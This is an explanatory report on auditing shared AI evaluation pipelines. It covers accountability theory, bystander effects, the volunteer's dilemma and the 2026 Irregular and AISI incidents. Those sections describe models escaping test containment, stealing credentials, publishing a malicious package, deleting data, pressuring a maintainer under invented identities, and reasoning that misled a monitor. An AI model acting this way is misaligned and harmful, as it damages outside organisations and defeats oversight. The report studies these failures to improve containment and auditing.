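# Who audits the evaluation pipelines that several AI developers share

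## Shared evaluation pipelines and why their checks can go undone

An evaluation pipeline is everything that the result of an AI model's test depends on: the tasks, the prompt, the software that runs the model, the machines it acts on, the grading, and the monitoring and logs. Developers such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use these tests to compare a new model with its rivals and to find out whether it could do serious damage, for instance by breaking into computer systems. Outside evaluators, which may be firms, non-profits or government institutes, carry out part of this testing, and many of them work for several competing developers at once.

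Sharing a pipeline saves work and makes scores comparable, but it also exposes every developer that uses it to the same faults, and each may assume that another has already looked for them. In 2026, a misconfigured test environment at one evaluator, Irregular, let models from four developers reach real companies' systems. No developer's routine checks had caught the mistake, but an audit might have. An audit here means that someone other than the people who built and ran a pipeline checks whether it works as its operators claim.

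### The parts of a pipeline

In a capture-the-flag security test, for example, the model must find a hidden piece of information, the flag, on a target system. The task consists of the target and the flag. The prompt specifies what the model should look for and the scope, meaning the systems and actions that the test permits. The harness is the software between the model and the target. It gives the model the prompt and tools such as a command line, then runs the model's commands and returns the output until the model submits an answer or reaches its limit on time or money.

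Those commands take effect in the test environment, a set of machines (usually virtual ones) and the network that joins them. Firewall rules and blocked internet connections keep the model's actions inside, and such controls are called containment. A run is one attempt by the model at one task. When the run ends, the grader compares the submitted answer with the flag; for other tasks, the grader may be a set of software tests, a second AI model or a person. Monitoring takes place during the run so that somebody can stop it. Logs remain afterwards, and the most important is the transcript, a step-by-step record of the run.

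No general rule fixes who owns which part, and arrangements differ from test to test. The usual pattern is roughly this:

| Part | Usual owner | A typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | The benchmark's authors, often a university group or non-profit; the evaluator, if the tasks are private | The answer is on the public web |
| Prompt | Whoever runs the test | The stated scope does not match what the environment allows |
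| Harness | The evaluator or an open-source project; developers often substitute their own | A setting handicaps one model |
| Test environment | The evaluator, often on machines rented from a cloud company | A route to the internet is open |
| Grader | The benchmark's authors write it; whoever runs the test operates it | It rejects correct answers |
| Monitoring | Split: the evaluator can watch the machines, the developer the requests to its model | Each side assumes that the other is watching |
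| Logs | Split in the same way | Neither side holds the full record |

The harness is perhaps the easiest of these parts to overlook, because scores are often published without any mention of it. On 3 September 2026 the organisation ARC Prize released two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

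The two harnesses differ in what the model retains from one step to the next. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes down. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays usable. The two headline runs also used different reasoning settings, but that explains little of the gap. With both at the maximum setting, the Standard harness scored 62.7% and the Provider Adapter harness scored 98.6%. With reasoning set to "none", the adapter run still reached 96.7%. The headline run with the lower score also cost more, at $26,098 against $18,817.

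ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different developers on equal terms, and the adapter to measure what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it, so neither score is a mistake. Problems arise when people compare a score from one harness with a score from the other. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, set Astra's 99.9% beside the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. OpenAI had objected to that harness weeks earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July. The two settings retain reasoning and condense conversations.

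ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning that the adapter preserves, which further complicates any audit of the result. Although ARC Prize is an independent evaluator, the score it published depends partly on a component that only the developer can inspect.

### What the developers have in common

Developers can share an evaluator, a piece of software or a benchmark, and the difference matters for who is able to check what.

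A common evaluator is one organisation that tests several developers' models, often in the same test environment. A fault in that environment can affect both results and containment. Each developer can in principle use its agreement with the evaluator to demand evidence. But the evaluator may owe confidentiality to all its customers, in which case no developer knows what the others have asked to see.

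Developers that share software each run their own tests on their own machines, using the same harness. Inspect, an open-source package from the UK AI Security Institute, is one such harness. Anyone can read the code of an open-source harness, which makes checking easier than it is at a private evaluator. But users typically have no contract with the maintainers, so they cannot demand a check. A bug is present wherever the faulty version runs, including in tests that a developer considers entirely in-house.

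Developers that share a benchmark use the same tasks and normally the same grader, though their harnesses and machines may differ. Defects in the benchmark distort every developer's scores but don't affect containment. For example, OpenAI found faulty tests in SWE-bench, a set of programming problems that it and other developers use. In practice, the sharing arrangements overlap. One evaluator may run a public benchmark on an open-source harness for four customers. A customer that has audited the evaluator still hasn't audited the benchmark's tasks.

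### Doing a check, answering for it, auditing it

Suppose an evaluator is about to start a capture-the-flag exercise, and someone should first confirm that the test machines cannot reach the internet. An engineer at the evaluator does the check by trying to open an outside connection and seeing it fail. The accountable party is the one party that must answer for whether the check was done, whoever carries it out. It might be the evaluator or the developer whose model is about to run. An auditor is separate from both the engineer and the accountable party, and examines the engineer's evidence or repeats the attempt.

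Everyday language does not distinguish these roles clearly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that responsibility overlaps with accountability, liability, blameworthiness and the duties of a role. The most important distinction for pipelines comes from the political theorist Dennis Thompson, whose *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014) takes responsibility to mean having contributed to an outcome, and accountability to mean having to answer for it or face sanctions. An engineer who forgets to test the connection has contributed to a failure, but whether anyone has to answer for the omission depends on what the parties agreed beforehand. People can also forget or put off an audit, so it needs an accountable party too.

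An auditor of a pipeline looks for two kinds of fault. The first is a wrong result, where the score does not measure what it is supposed to because a task is defective, a grader makes a mistake or a harness setting limits the model's performance. This harms the people who rely on the score. If the logs are good, an auditor can find the error months later, and the evaluator can regrade the transcripts or repeat the runs.

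The other fault is failed containment, where the model's actions leave the test environment. The victims may be outsiders who never heard of the test, and correcting the report does not undo a break-in, so the audit has to come before the run as well as after it. Containment and scoring can fail independently, so evidence about one fault is little help in judging the other. In a separate set-up, ARC Prize gave Astra a sandbox, a closed-off space for running its own code, and reported seeing no evidence that it tried to break out. That is reassuring about the model's conduct in those runs, but it does not establish that the sandbox would have held against an attempt.

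### Many hands, many bystanders

In government, so many officials contribute in so many ways to a decision that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. Thompson (1980) called this the "problem of many hands". Nissenbaum (1996) applied the idea to computing in *Accountability in a computerized society*, placing it first among four barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which she wrote with three co-authors, applied the four barriers to machine learning. An evaluation pipeline fits Thompson's description well. A university group wrote the tasks, volunteers maintain the harness, an evaluator configured the network, a cloud company supplied the machines and a developer supplied the model. After a failure, each can point to a part that someone else was responsible for.

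People in this situation can easily excuse themselves by saying, "If I don't do it, someone else will." *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) shows why nobody should accept this excuse. It shifts responsibility to the others, but each of them can offer it too, and if it is valid for one then no one is responsible. Thompson also recommends describing the failure narrowly. It may be impossible to say who caused the harm from an oil spill, but fairly easy to say who skipped the usual safety precautions at the well. Similarly, many people share responsibility for "a model attacked a company", but only a few for "nobody tested the outbound connection on Monday".

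This is mostly an account of blame after the event. The classic evidence on whether the presence of others also makes people less likely to act comes from *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, by the social psychologists Darley and Latané (1968). They recruited 72 New York University students for what the students thought was a discussion of personal problems over an intercom. Each student sat alone in a small room, and the other voices were recordings. One recorded speaker mentioned in his first turn that he was prone to seizures. In his second turn he spoke calmly at first, then began to stammer, choke and call for help, and his voice cut off 125 seconds into that turn. The experimenters varied how many other people each student believed were listening, and timed how long the student took to leave the room and report the emergency.

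Of the 13 students who thought that they alone could hear the victim, 85% reported the seizure before his voice cut off. The figure was 62% (of 26 students) when they thought one other person was listening, and 31% (of 13) when they thought four others were. Everyone in the first group eventually reported it, compared with 62% of those who thought four others were listening. Darley and Latané suggest that responsibility and any blame spread over the group, and that each student could tell herself somebody was already dealing with it because she could not see the others. Many of those who stayed put had trembling hands and asked afterwards whether the victim was all right, so they were not indifferent.

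These percentages describe one bystander, but what matters to the victim is whether anyone helps. If five people each act with probability 0.31, independently, then the probability that at least one acts is 1 − 0.69^5, or about 84%, almost the same as for a lone bystander. Darley and Latané did a similar calculation over time and found that the group's disadvantage came early on. After 45 seconds, a lone bystander would have helped in about half of cases and a group of five in none. So the experiment is evidence of delay more than of lasting neglect. Delay still matters for containment, because a check made after the run is too late to serve its purpose. But companies with contracts and weeks to plan are in a very different situation from students in a sudden emergency, so the effect sizes should not be applied to them.

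Adding more checkers, a natural response to a missed check, can make things worse. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned against adding safeguards without thought in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, a 2004 article about calls to post more guards at American nuclear facilities after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* summarizes three ways the argument says extra safeguards can backfire: an added component can introduce a fault that disables all the others, as an insider among the new guards might; people can slacken because they believe others will do the job; and feeling safer can tempt everyone to take greater risks. Don Norman, who writes on design, gives an example in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004). More than 100 people had reviewed NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because switches were installed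 upside down. Norman only suspects that the number of reviewers contributed to the crash, and a single case cannot show that it did.

Norman also insists that redundancy helps only if the added checks are independent. If four developers sharing a pipeline all read the same summary from the same evaluator, the environment has been checked only once, by the evaluator.

The extent of this slackening is less certain. When Ghaffarzadegan simulated a guard force on Sagan's assumptions, slackening wasted effort and made the insider problem worse, but extra guards reduced security because of the insider problem. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reports two laboratory experiments in which people searched images for rare targets, alone or as one of two successive inspectors. Second inspectors spent significantly less time searching when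 they could see the first inspector's marks, but showed no sign of slackening when they could not. Even so, pairs found more targets than individuals in both experiments. Some earlier work on people who monitor a system side by side is less encouraging. In one study that Cymek reviews, pairs verified no more in total than one person working alone. On this evidence, a second audit usually helps, and it helps more if the second auditor starts without seeing the first auditor's conclusions.

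### The volunteer's dilemma

A check can go undone without anyone being careless. *The Problem of Prevention* (Benoît and Dubra, 2007) argues that insufficient care often results from rational calculation, and counts safety redundancies among the causes. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) had already modelled this calculation in its simplest form, as a game in which one volunteer can benefit an entire group. Diekmann explicitly links the game to the diffusion of responsibility that Darley and Latané described.

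Suppose n developers depend on one pipeline and decide at the same time whether to audit it. If at least one does, every developer gains b, including those that did not audit. If none does, all get zero. Each developer that audits also loses c, which is smaller than b, so the audit is worth doing.

No choice is best whatever the others do. A developer should audit if nobody else will, and should save its money if somebody else will. There are n stable outcomes in which exactly one developer audits, but each developer prefers the ones in which it is not the auditor, and nothing in the game picks between them. If all behave alike, the only stable outcome is one in which each audits with some probability p. That probability must leave a developer indifferent between its two options. Auditing yields b − c for certain. Waiting yields b if at least one of the other n − 1 developers audits. Hence

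b − c = b × [1 − (1 − p)^(n−1)]

which simplifies to (1 − p)^(n−1) = c/b, and so

p = 1 − (c/b)^(1/(n−1)).

The probability that nobody audits is (1 − p)^n, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). For an audit that costs a fifth of what it is worth to each developer, c/b = 0.2, the formulas give:

| Developers | Each audits with probability | Nobody audits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% |
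| 4 | 42% | 12% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |

In the first row, a sole customer always audits, because b exceeds c and no other developer could do the audit instead. As the group grows, the chance that nobody audits rises towards a limit of c/b, here 20%. The cost of the audit matters at least as much as the number of developers. If the audit costs half of what it is worth, nobody audits in 25% of cases with two developers and in about 40% with four.

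Developers also waste effort by duplicating audits. With four developers and c/b = 0.2, two or more of them run the same audit about 55% of the time. Each developer's average payoff is b − c, the same as if it had audited every time regardless of the others, so it gains nothing from sharing.

This analysis makes the strong assumptions that the developers are identical, that they do not communicate, and that one audit is enough. Real developers differ, and one with far more at stake, or with an existing security team, may be the obvious volunteer. They can also talk, although competition and confidentiality make this harder. If they can only observe one another, each must decide how long to wait in the hope that another will act first, as Weesie (1994) shows in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*. This resembles the slow response of the bystanders of 1968. Splitting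 the cost among volunteers can weaken the effect of group size or even reverse it. In experiments, people volunteer more often than the formula implies, but still less often in larger groups. The percentages are best read as an illustration of how the problem grows.

A single audit may also miss the fault. Cymek calculates that if inspectors each catch 70% of defects, two fully independent ones catch 91% and three catch 97.3%. When audits are that fallible, a second one has value, and the game understates how many are worth doing. The game also counts only the audit's benefit to a developer, b, and leaves out the benefit to everyone else, including the companies that an escaping model might attack. For containment, b may therefore be well below the audit's value to society. If b is less than c, even a sole customer will not audit.

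Naming one developer as the auditor removes the dilemma. That developer knows nobody else will audit, and since b exceeds c, it prefers to audit. The others have no reason to duplicate the work. In the example with four developers, the group's total gain rises from 3.2b to 3.8b, and the chance that nobody audits falls from 12% to zero. Thompson proposed much the same remedy without the mathematics. He would appoint overseers in advance and hold them accountable for monitoring the organisation's structure, so that it is clear whom to blame if they fail.

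Outside the game, naming a party to do the audit is not enough. If that party loses more from the audit than it gains, someone has to pay it to do the work or penalise it for not doing so, and the other developers need a way to verify that the audit took place. Choosing the party is also difficult. Thompson wants overseers who are both independent and knowledgeable, but concedes that these requirements conflict, because detailed knowledge of an organisation tends to come from working inside it. The evaluator knows its own test environment better than any customer does, but it also has the most to lose from reporting a fault in it.

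## The Irregular incidents of 2026: one test environment, four developers

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all use Irregular, an evaluator with offices in Israel and the United States, to test models for security risks before release. Irregular's misconfigured test environment let four developers' models break into outside organisations' systems.

Irregular's August postmortem, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, describes one of the exercises, in which the model had to help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get at sensitive data in a production database. Irregular simulated the employer's network and put the target inside it. Before a model's release, Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations on it and on at least one other model for comparison, and finishes the work in 48 to 72 hours.

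Developers lower a model's safeguards for such tests to learn what it can do without them. Anthropic left out the classifiers and monitoring that normally block misuse, though the models kept their safety training. The test environment was therefore the main barrier between the models and computers outside the test.

### How the incidents came to light

The developers have acknowledged five sets of runs. The details below come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its longer September assessment, and OpenAI (2026). Those about Google and Meta come mainly from Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* and EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*.

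| Date of the runs | Developer and model | Outside organisations entered | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Anthropic: an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | More than one; no number published | 9 September |
| From April | Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model | Three | 30 July |
| May | Google: a Gemini model that it has not named | Three | 18 September |
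| Early July | Meta: Muse Spark 1.1 | One | 5 August |
| No date given | OpenAI: a model that it has not named | One | 4 August |

The numbers in the third column should not be added up, because according to Irregular several customers' models attacked the same website.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a different test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The accident prompted Anthropic to search its own transcripts for anything similar, starting on Thursday 23 July. That day it found runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, and it stopped all its cyber evaluations. By Friday it had identified three incidents. On Monday 27 July it notified Irregular and began notifying the three organisations. By the end of the week it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

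Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July. It also alerted Meta, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI model ‘hacked’ another company's systems during testing*. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular informed all the developers concerned in late July, although Anthropic says it informed Irregular.

When Anthropic stopped its own tests on 23 July, it protected outsiders only from its own models. Anthropic had found the fault but had no direct way to halt the tests of Irregular's other customers, who had no reason to stop until Irregular learned of the fault and told them. For OpenAI, that took six days. None of the published accounts mentions a break-in during that interval.

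Publication took much longer. Anthropic disclosed its incidents first, on 30 July, and OpenAI and Meta followed within a week. Irregular published its postmortem on 14 August. Google's incidents became public only when it confirmed them to reporters on 18 September, seven weeks after Anthropic's disclosure.

The internet was reachable from at least one exercise during the January run, some six months before anyone noticed, and was also reachable during Meta's run in early July. Nobody has explained whether the connection stayed open throughout or opened only in certain tests. If either Irregular or Anthropic had noticed the internet access in the January run within a few weeks, they could have closed the connection before any of the later incidents with known dates.

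### The harm to outside organisations

In July, Anthropic judged that the four Opus 4.7 runs had the most serious impact. The model took credentials from a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, and got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data. According to the September assessment, the model also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

Mythos 5 affected organisations it had not singled out. It published a malicious package on the public registry from which most Python software is installed, and within about an hour, 15 outside systems had downloaded and run it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies, which install new packages to inspect them. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter that company's live database. The internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke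 into one company's application before it stopped. In January, the early version of Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

The other developers have published less. OpenAI's model exploited a real website and operated it with credentials the model had found. Irregular found no effect beyond the site's own data. EconoTimes relays that Meta's model accessed information and changed a website's database. Google's model entered the systems of one company that shared the fictional target's name and of two others whose login details it had found in public repositories. Google told the Wall Street Journal that the hacks had not harmed the companies, which it did not name.

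According to Irregular, the website with the matching name lacked several common security practices and would have been easy for most leading models to break into. That may explain why models from different developers succeeded there. One small organisation therefore suffered repeated intrusions by models from different customers of the same evaluator, and someone would have had to compare those customers' logs to see the pattern.

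### The prompt and the network

Anthropic told Claude in its prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but Claude did have internet access through the network Irregular had built. Neither company checked the prompt against the network before the runs.

The developer and the evaluator could each have assumed that the other had done so. A developer that hires a specialist to build an isolated network may take the isolation for granted, and the evaluator may suppose that a customer who wanted an unusual set-up would have asked for one. Irregular also regards controlled internet access as essential to some tests, because real attackers use the internet and a simulation without it is less realistic. An Irregular engineer who noticed an open connection might therefore not have recognised it as a fault. Only the prompt, or some other agreed description of the exercise, showed that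 the connection should have been closed.

In its July post, Anthropic calls the cause a "misunderstanding" with its partner in one place and a "misconfiguration" in another. A misunderstanding would involve both companies, which should put their agreements in writing, while a misconfiguration would be a mistake by Irregular, which set up the machines. OpenAI and Meta both describe a misconfiguration, and Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, has since come close to accepting that description. EconoTimes reports that he told a Bloomberg conference in London on 3 November that the isolation controls were not configured for the tests, and cited time pressure. Irregular has not said who set the timetable, but the customers' launch dates probably influenced it, since the tests precede a release.

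A second mistake made the open connection more dangerous. Irregular's engineers invented a company name for the exercise that matched a real domain. Irregular normally checks invented names against existing companies and websites, but its initial review missed this little-known domain. The model's instructions included both the company's name and the internal addresses at which to find it. When a model had trouble reaching the simulated target, it could look up the name and find a real website. The match would have been harmless if the internet had been blocked. A unique name would have made the open connection less likely to lead to that particular victim, but it would not have protected everyone, since neither Mythos 5 nor the internal research model needed a matching name to find other organisations.

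Afterwards, both companies listed checks that might have prevented the incidents or revealed them earlier:

| Check | Who named it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Test every path to the internet | Anthropic, as open to both sides | Before the runs |
| Document each exercise's set-up and assumptions and agree them with the customer | Irregular | Before the runs |
| Search again for real companies and domains that match invented names | Irregular | Before each run, because new domains keep appearing |
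| State in the prompt which systems are in scope | Anthropic | Before the runs |
| Monitor the logs in real time | Anthropic, for both sides; Irregular says it needs better tools | During the runs |
| Review transcripts and network logs more thoroughly | Anthropic, for both sides; Irregular is expanding manual review | After the runs |

OpenAI promised to review how it identifies risky outside evaluations, agrees on their scope, assesses requests for internet access, and sets expectations for isolation, monitoring and stopping a test. A developer that already had firm procedures for these would have had a reason to ask Irregular for proof that its test environment was isolated.

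Anthropic argued in July that a clearer statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. Its later experiments only partly support this. Researchers replayed the Mythos 5 transcript from shortly before its harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, 40% of the time when three more steps separated the reminder from the action, and never without a reminder. The replays began after the model had started on its plan, so a rule at the very start might work better. But the runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and a safeguard that weakens within three steps does not adequately replace blocking the connection.

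### What a sample of transcripts would have found

Reviewing transcripts can catch these incidents, but reviewers must search many runs to find a few. In July Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have obtained internet access, and found six in which the model had broken into a real organisation's systems, or about one in 23,500.

Suppose a reviewer reads a fraction f of the transcripts, chosen at random. Each of the six has a probability of 1 − f of staying out of the sample, so the chance that the sample includes at least one is very nearly

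1 − (1 − f)^6.

For a 1% sample, or about 1,400 transcripts, this is 1 − 0.99^6, which is about 6%. To have a 95% chance, the reviewer needs

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 0.39,

or some 55,000 transcripts. Finding one bad run also isn't the same as finding all the incidents. Four of the six runs belonged to the Opus 4.7 incident, and the other two incidents had one run each. A sample that covers all three must include both of the single runs and at least one of the four, which has probability f² × [1 − (1 − f)^4].

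| Share of transcripts read | Number | Chance of at least one of the six runs | Chance of covering all three incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,400 | 6% | Below 0.001% |
| 10% | 14,100 | 47% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 28,200 | 74% | 2% |
| 39% | 55,400 | 95% | 13% |

All these figures are based on the assumption that a reviewer who opens the right transcript recognises what happened. If reviewers miss three in ten, the sample needed for a 95% chance rises to about 79,000. They may miss more, because according to Irregular the break-ins usually came late in a simulation, often after hundreds of turns. The model is also supposed to attack something in a hacking exercise, so the logs are full of behaviour that looks like an attack, and ordinary monitoring tools flag most of the model's legitimate actions. Reading 55,000 transcripts at ten minutes each would take one person more than four years of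 full-time work.

The ratio of six to 141,006 covers all the transcripts that Anthropic searched, and the rate within the faulty exercises alone may have been much higher. Irregular reports fewer than one incident in 10,000 advanced simulations. At that rate, a customer that read every transcript from 5,000 runs would have had at least a 60% chance of finding no break-ins, even if the runs had internet access throughout.

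A connection test before the run checks directly for an open route to the internet, so it works even if break-ins are rare. If the machines can reach the internet, an engineer's first attempt to connect will show it within minutes.

The test has to cover the right machines, however. In the Opus 4.7 incident, the container running the exercise had direct internet access, so the simplest test would have exposed the fault. Mythos 5 reached the internet with credentials it found inside the exercise. A test from the machine on which the model started, without those credentials, might well have failed to connect and given false reassurance. This is presumably why Anthropic recommends validating "all internet access paths" rather than trying one connection. The test also can't detect faults introduced by later changes to the environment's settings, so someone has to repeat it for each configuration.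 If Irregular means to allow some internet access, the engineer also needs to know exactly which connections should succeed.

### Anthropic's second search

In July, Anthropic used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts rather than drawing a random sample. The search was fast but missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator it had asked to investigate. The missing set contained the January incident, which brought the total to seven runs.

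The July search had failed in choosing which runs to examine, and reading those runs more carefully could not have made up for that. The gap emerged when Anthropic had to hand over its evidence to someone else, before the outside investigation had properly begun.

Anthropic then broadened its search as far as it could, to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This is much better evidence than the July scan provided, but it still depends on an AI model having read 9.2 million transcripts correctly.

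The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that almost no other developer could search on this scale, and that legal duties to report incidents begin only once a company knows of one. But the search had to be this large partly because the records were poor. If Irregular and Anthropic had kept a list of which exercises ran with which network settings, Anthropic could have gone straight to the affected runs. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary from October, suggests that customers ask their evaluators whether, if a configuration error came to light in three months, they could tell which customers' runs had used the faulty configuration.

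Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had disclosed in July. It reports that its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably catch this sort of behaviour. New monitors that check the model's reasoning afterwards caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because its reasoning made such a persuasive case that its surroundings were simulated. A monitor that relies on the model's explanation can repeat the model's mistake, but a network log would show an outside connection regardless of that explanation.

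### One issue or several?

Irregular says that everything its customers disclosed stems from the same underlying issue, and that it "originated from a single evaluation scenario". Pardesi and Dey of Reuters quote a spokesperson who called Meta's case the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had already made public.

Anthropic, by contrast, describes a different fictional scenario in each of its three July incidents. In one, the invented company shared its name with a real domain. In another, the model read an invented company's instructions to its software developers and acted on them. The third ended in a search across thousands of unrelated targets. The models did not all reach the internet by the same route either.

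Irregular's postmortem is mostly about the matching name. Irregular also mentions one other website, with a somewhat similar name, where a model found publicly posted credentials, but does not discuss the malicious package or the 9,000 scanned targets. Google says its model used publicly posted credentials to enter two companies, while Irregular mentions only one instance.

The accounts are partly compatible. If Irregular failed to isolate a whole group of exercises, one fault in the environment could have affected several scenarios, and Irregular could fairly call it one issue. Lahav's remark about isolation controls fits this reading, as does an unnamed source's statement in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) that Irregular cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it had a new containment process. But the claim about a single scenario remains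 hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report, and Irregular has not explained the discrepancy.

If one scenario was at fault, disabling it solves the problem, and Irregular says it disabled "the affected evaluation" at first. But if the fault lay in settings that several scenarios shared, an auditor should check every exercise built on those settings, for every customer, including exercises in which nothing went wrong.

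Accounts also differ on how much the incidents reveal about the models. Irregular says they show nothing notable about any particular model's capabilities or behaviour. Constantin similarly argues that what looked like four developers losing control of their models was mostly a problem of managing one supplier. Anthropic took roughly the same view in July, when it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning that the models were not pursuing aims of their own.

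Anthropic's July account relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, which called the internet a simulation. By September, Anthropic thought it had been too quick to treat those statements as evidence of what the models believed. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from its run one at a time, the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly said so in about 1% of cases. Adding more evidence that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge the possibility, but did not significantly change its actions. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was live deterred it from its original route. Anthropic calls this behavior biased reasoning and recklessness, and considers both forms of misalignment.

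Even after the revision, Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. But the revision undermines any argument that a truthful prompt would have been enough to prevent them.

### What the companies disclosed

In *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, published on 7 August, two days after Meta's announcement, Martin (2026) reported asking Irregular whether the three customers then known were the only ones affected. A spokesperson replied that the investigation was continuing and that the company could not "go into further details". Irregular said that there were "no current open issues", but would not clarify whether "issues" meant misconfigurations or undisclosed incidents. It later emerged that Google had also been affected and that Irregular had already told the developers concerned.

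Irregular may have owed its customers confidentiality, and it describes its timing as a courtesy to them. It says in the postmortem that it published after public comments from "all relevant customers". Google's confirmation came five weeks after the postmortem appeared, so that statement was wrong at the time, unless Irregular added it later. The only company able to see the full extent of the fault would not describe it to other developers, outside organisations or lawmakers.

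Martin also questioned Irregular's insistence that the incidents had not involved "a sophisticated cyber action". Anthropic had written that Mythos 5 went to "extensive lengths" to publish its package. Both descriptions can be true, since a persistent effort may use simple methods, but Irregular's phrase gives little idea of what the model did. None of the four companies answered Martin's questions about possible legal action by the victims or contact from law enforcement.

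Other critics focused on the fault itself. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Semafor that keeping models off the internet during a test was a matter of "basic control measures". Matt Fredrikson, who runs Gray Swan, another firm that tests models before release, was more sympathetic and thought the field probably needed new best practices. Mittelsteadt's argument is stronger for these incidents, because the models used a connection that was already open. Irregular concedes that better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents of this kind, but doubts that this will remain true as models improve. Its postmortem gives few details of how the company fixed the problem, as CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* notes, so outsiders cannot check the fix.

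Google gave two reasons for not having disclosed its incidents. It did not regard them as misalignment, because each time Gemini stopped after identifying the service it had broken into as real. It also thought the hacks did not warrant a public announcement, because they had not harmed the companies. Google had notified the companies and worked with Irregular to change the testing process.

Neither reason concerns the test environment. Containment had failed regardless of what the model did after a break-in, and other users of the pipeline had an interest in knowing how far the failure extended. Three stops in a row are also weak evidence about the model, because a model that stopped only half the time would still have a one in eight chance of stopping all three times. Anthropic's internal research model stopped too, but when researchers replayed its run from earlier points, it continued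 the attack on most attempts. Anthropic had announced the basic fault by 30 July, so Google's silence probably did not leave anyone exposed to an open connection, but it did conceal a fourth developer's involvement for seven weeks.

Meta promised a "full retrospective once we have all the facts". EconoTimes summarises some findings attributed to the company: the test took place in early July, the model changed a website's database, and Meta's security team reviewed more than 10,000 records of the model's activity. This second-hand account does not explain how Meta failed to notice that the model had access to the internet. The US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) had raised that point in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, on 7 August. Although Irregular had run the test environment, she questioned Meta's containment, its detection of anomalies and its procedure for authorising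 tests with reduced safeguards. She evidently thought Meta still had to answer for these things after hiring an evaluator.

Irregular has promised a white paper on how to contain models and run cyber evaluations securely, and OpenAI has said it will take part. EconoTimes reported that the paper had no publication date as of 3 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's investigation of the Anthropic incidents is separate from the report it released on 5 November about Anthropic's internal AI research.

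## The UK AI Security Institute's test of July 2026

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation within the UK government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Developers let it test their models, often before release. In the last week of July 2026, while Anthropic was tracing the break-ins from Irregular's misconfigured environment, AISI had an incident of its own. Unlike Irregular, AISI had opened the internet connection on purpose.

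AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes a test comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for capture-the-flag exercises. Between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran seven models on the ranges, for a total of 122 runs. AISI gave the models internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In ten of the runs, models took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that AISI had not authorised.

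| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the model mistook two unconnected software developers for legitimate targets because of coincidental matches in the material it had gathered. AISI found no real-world harm, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert.

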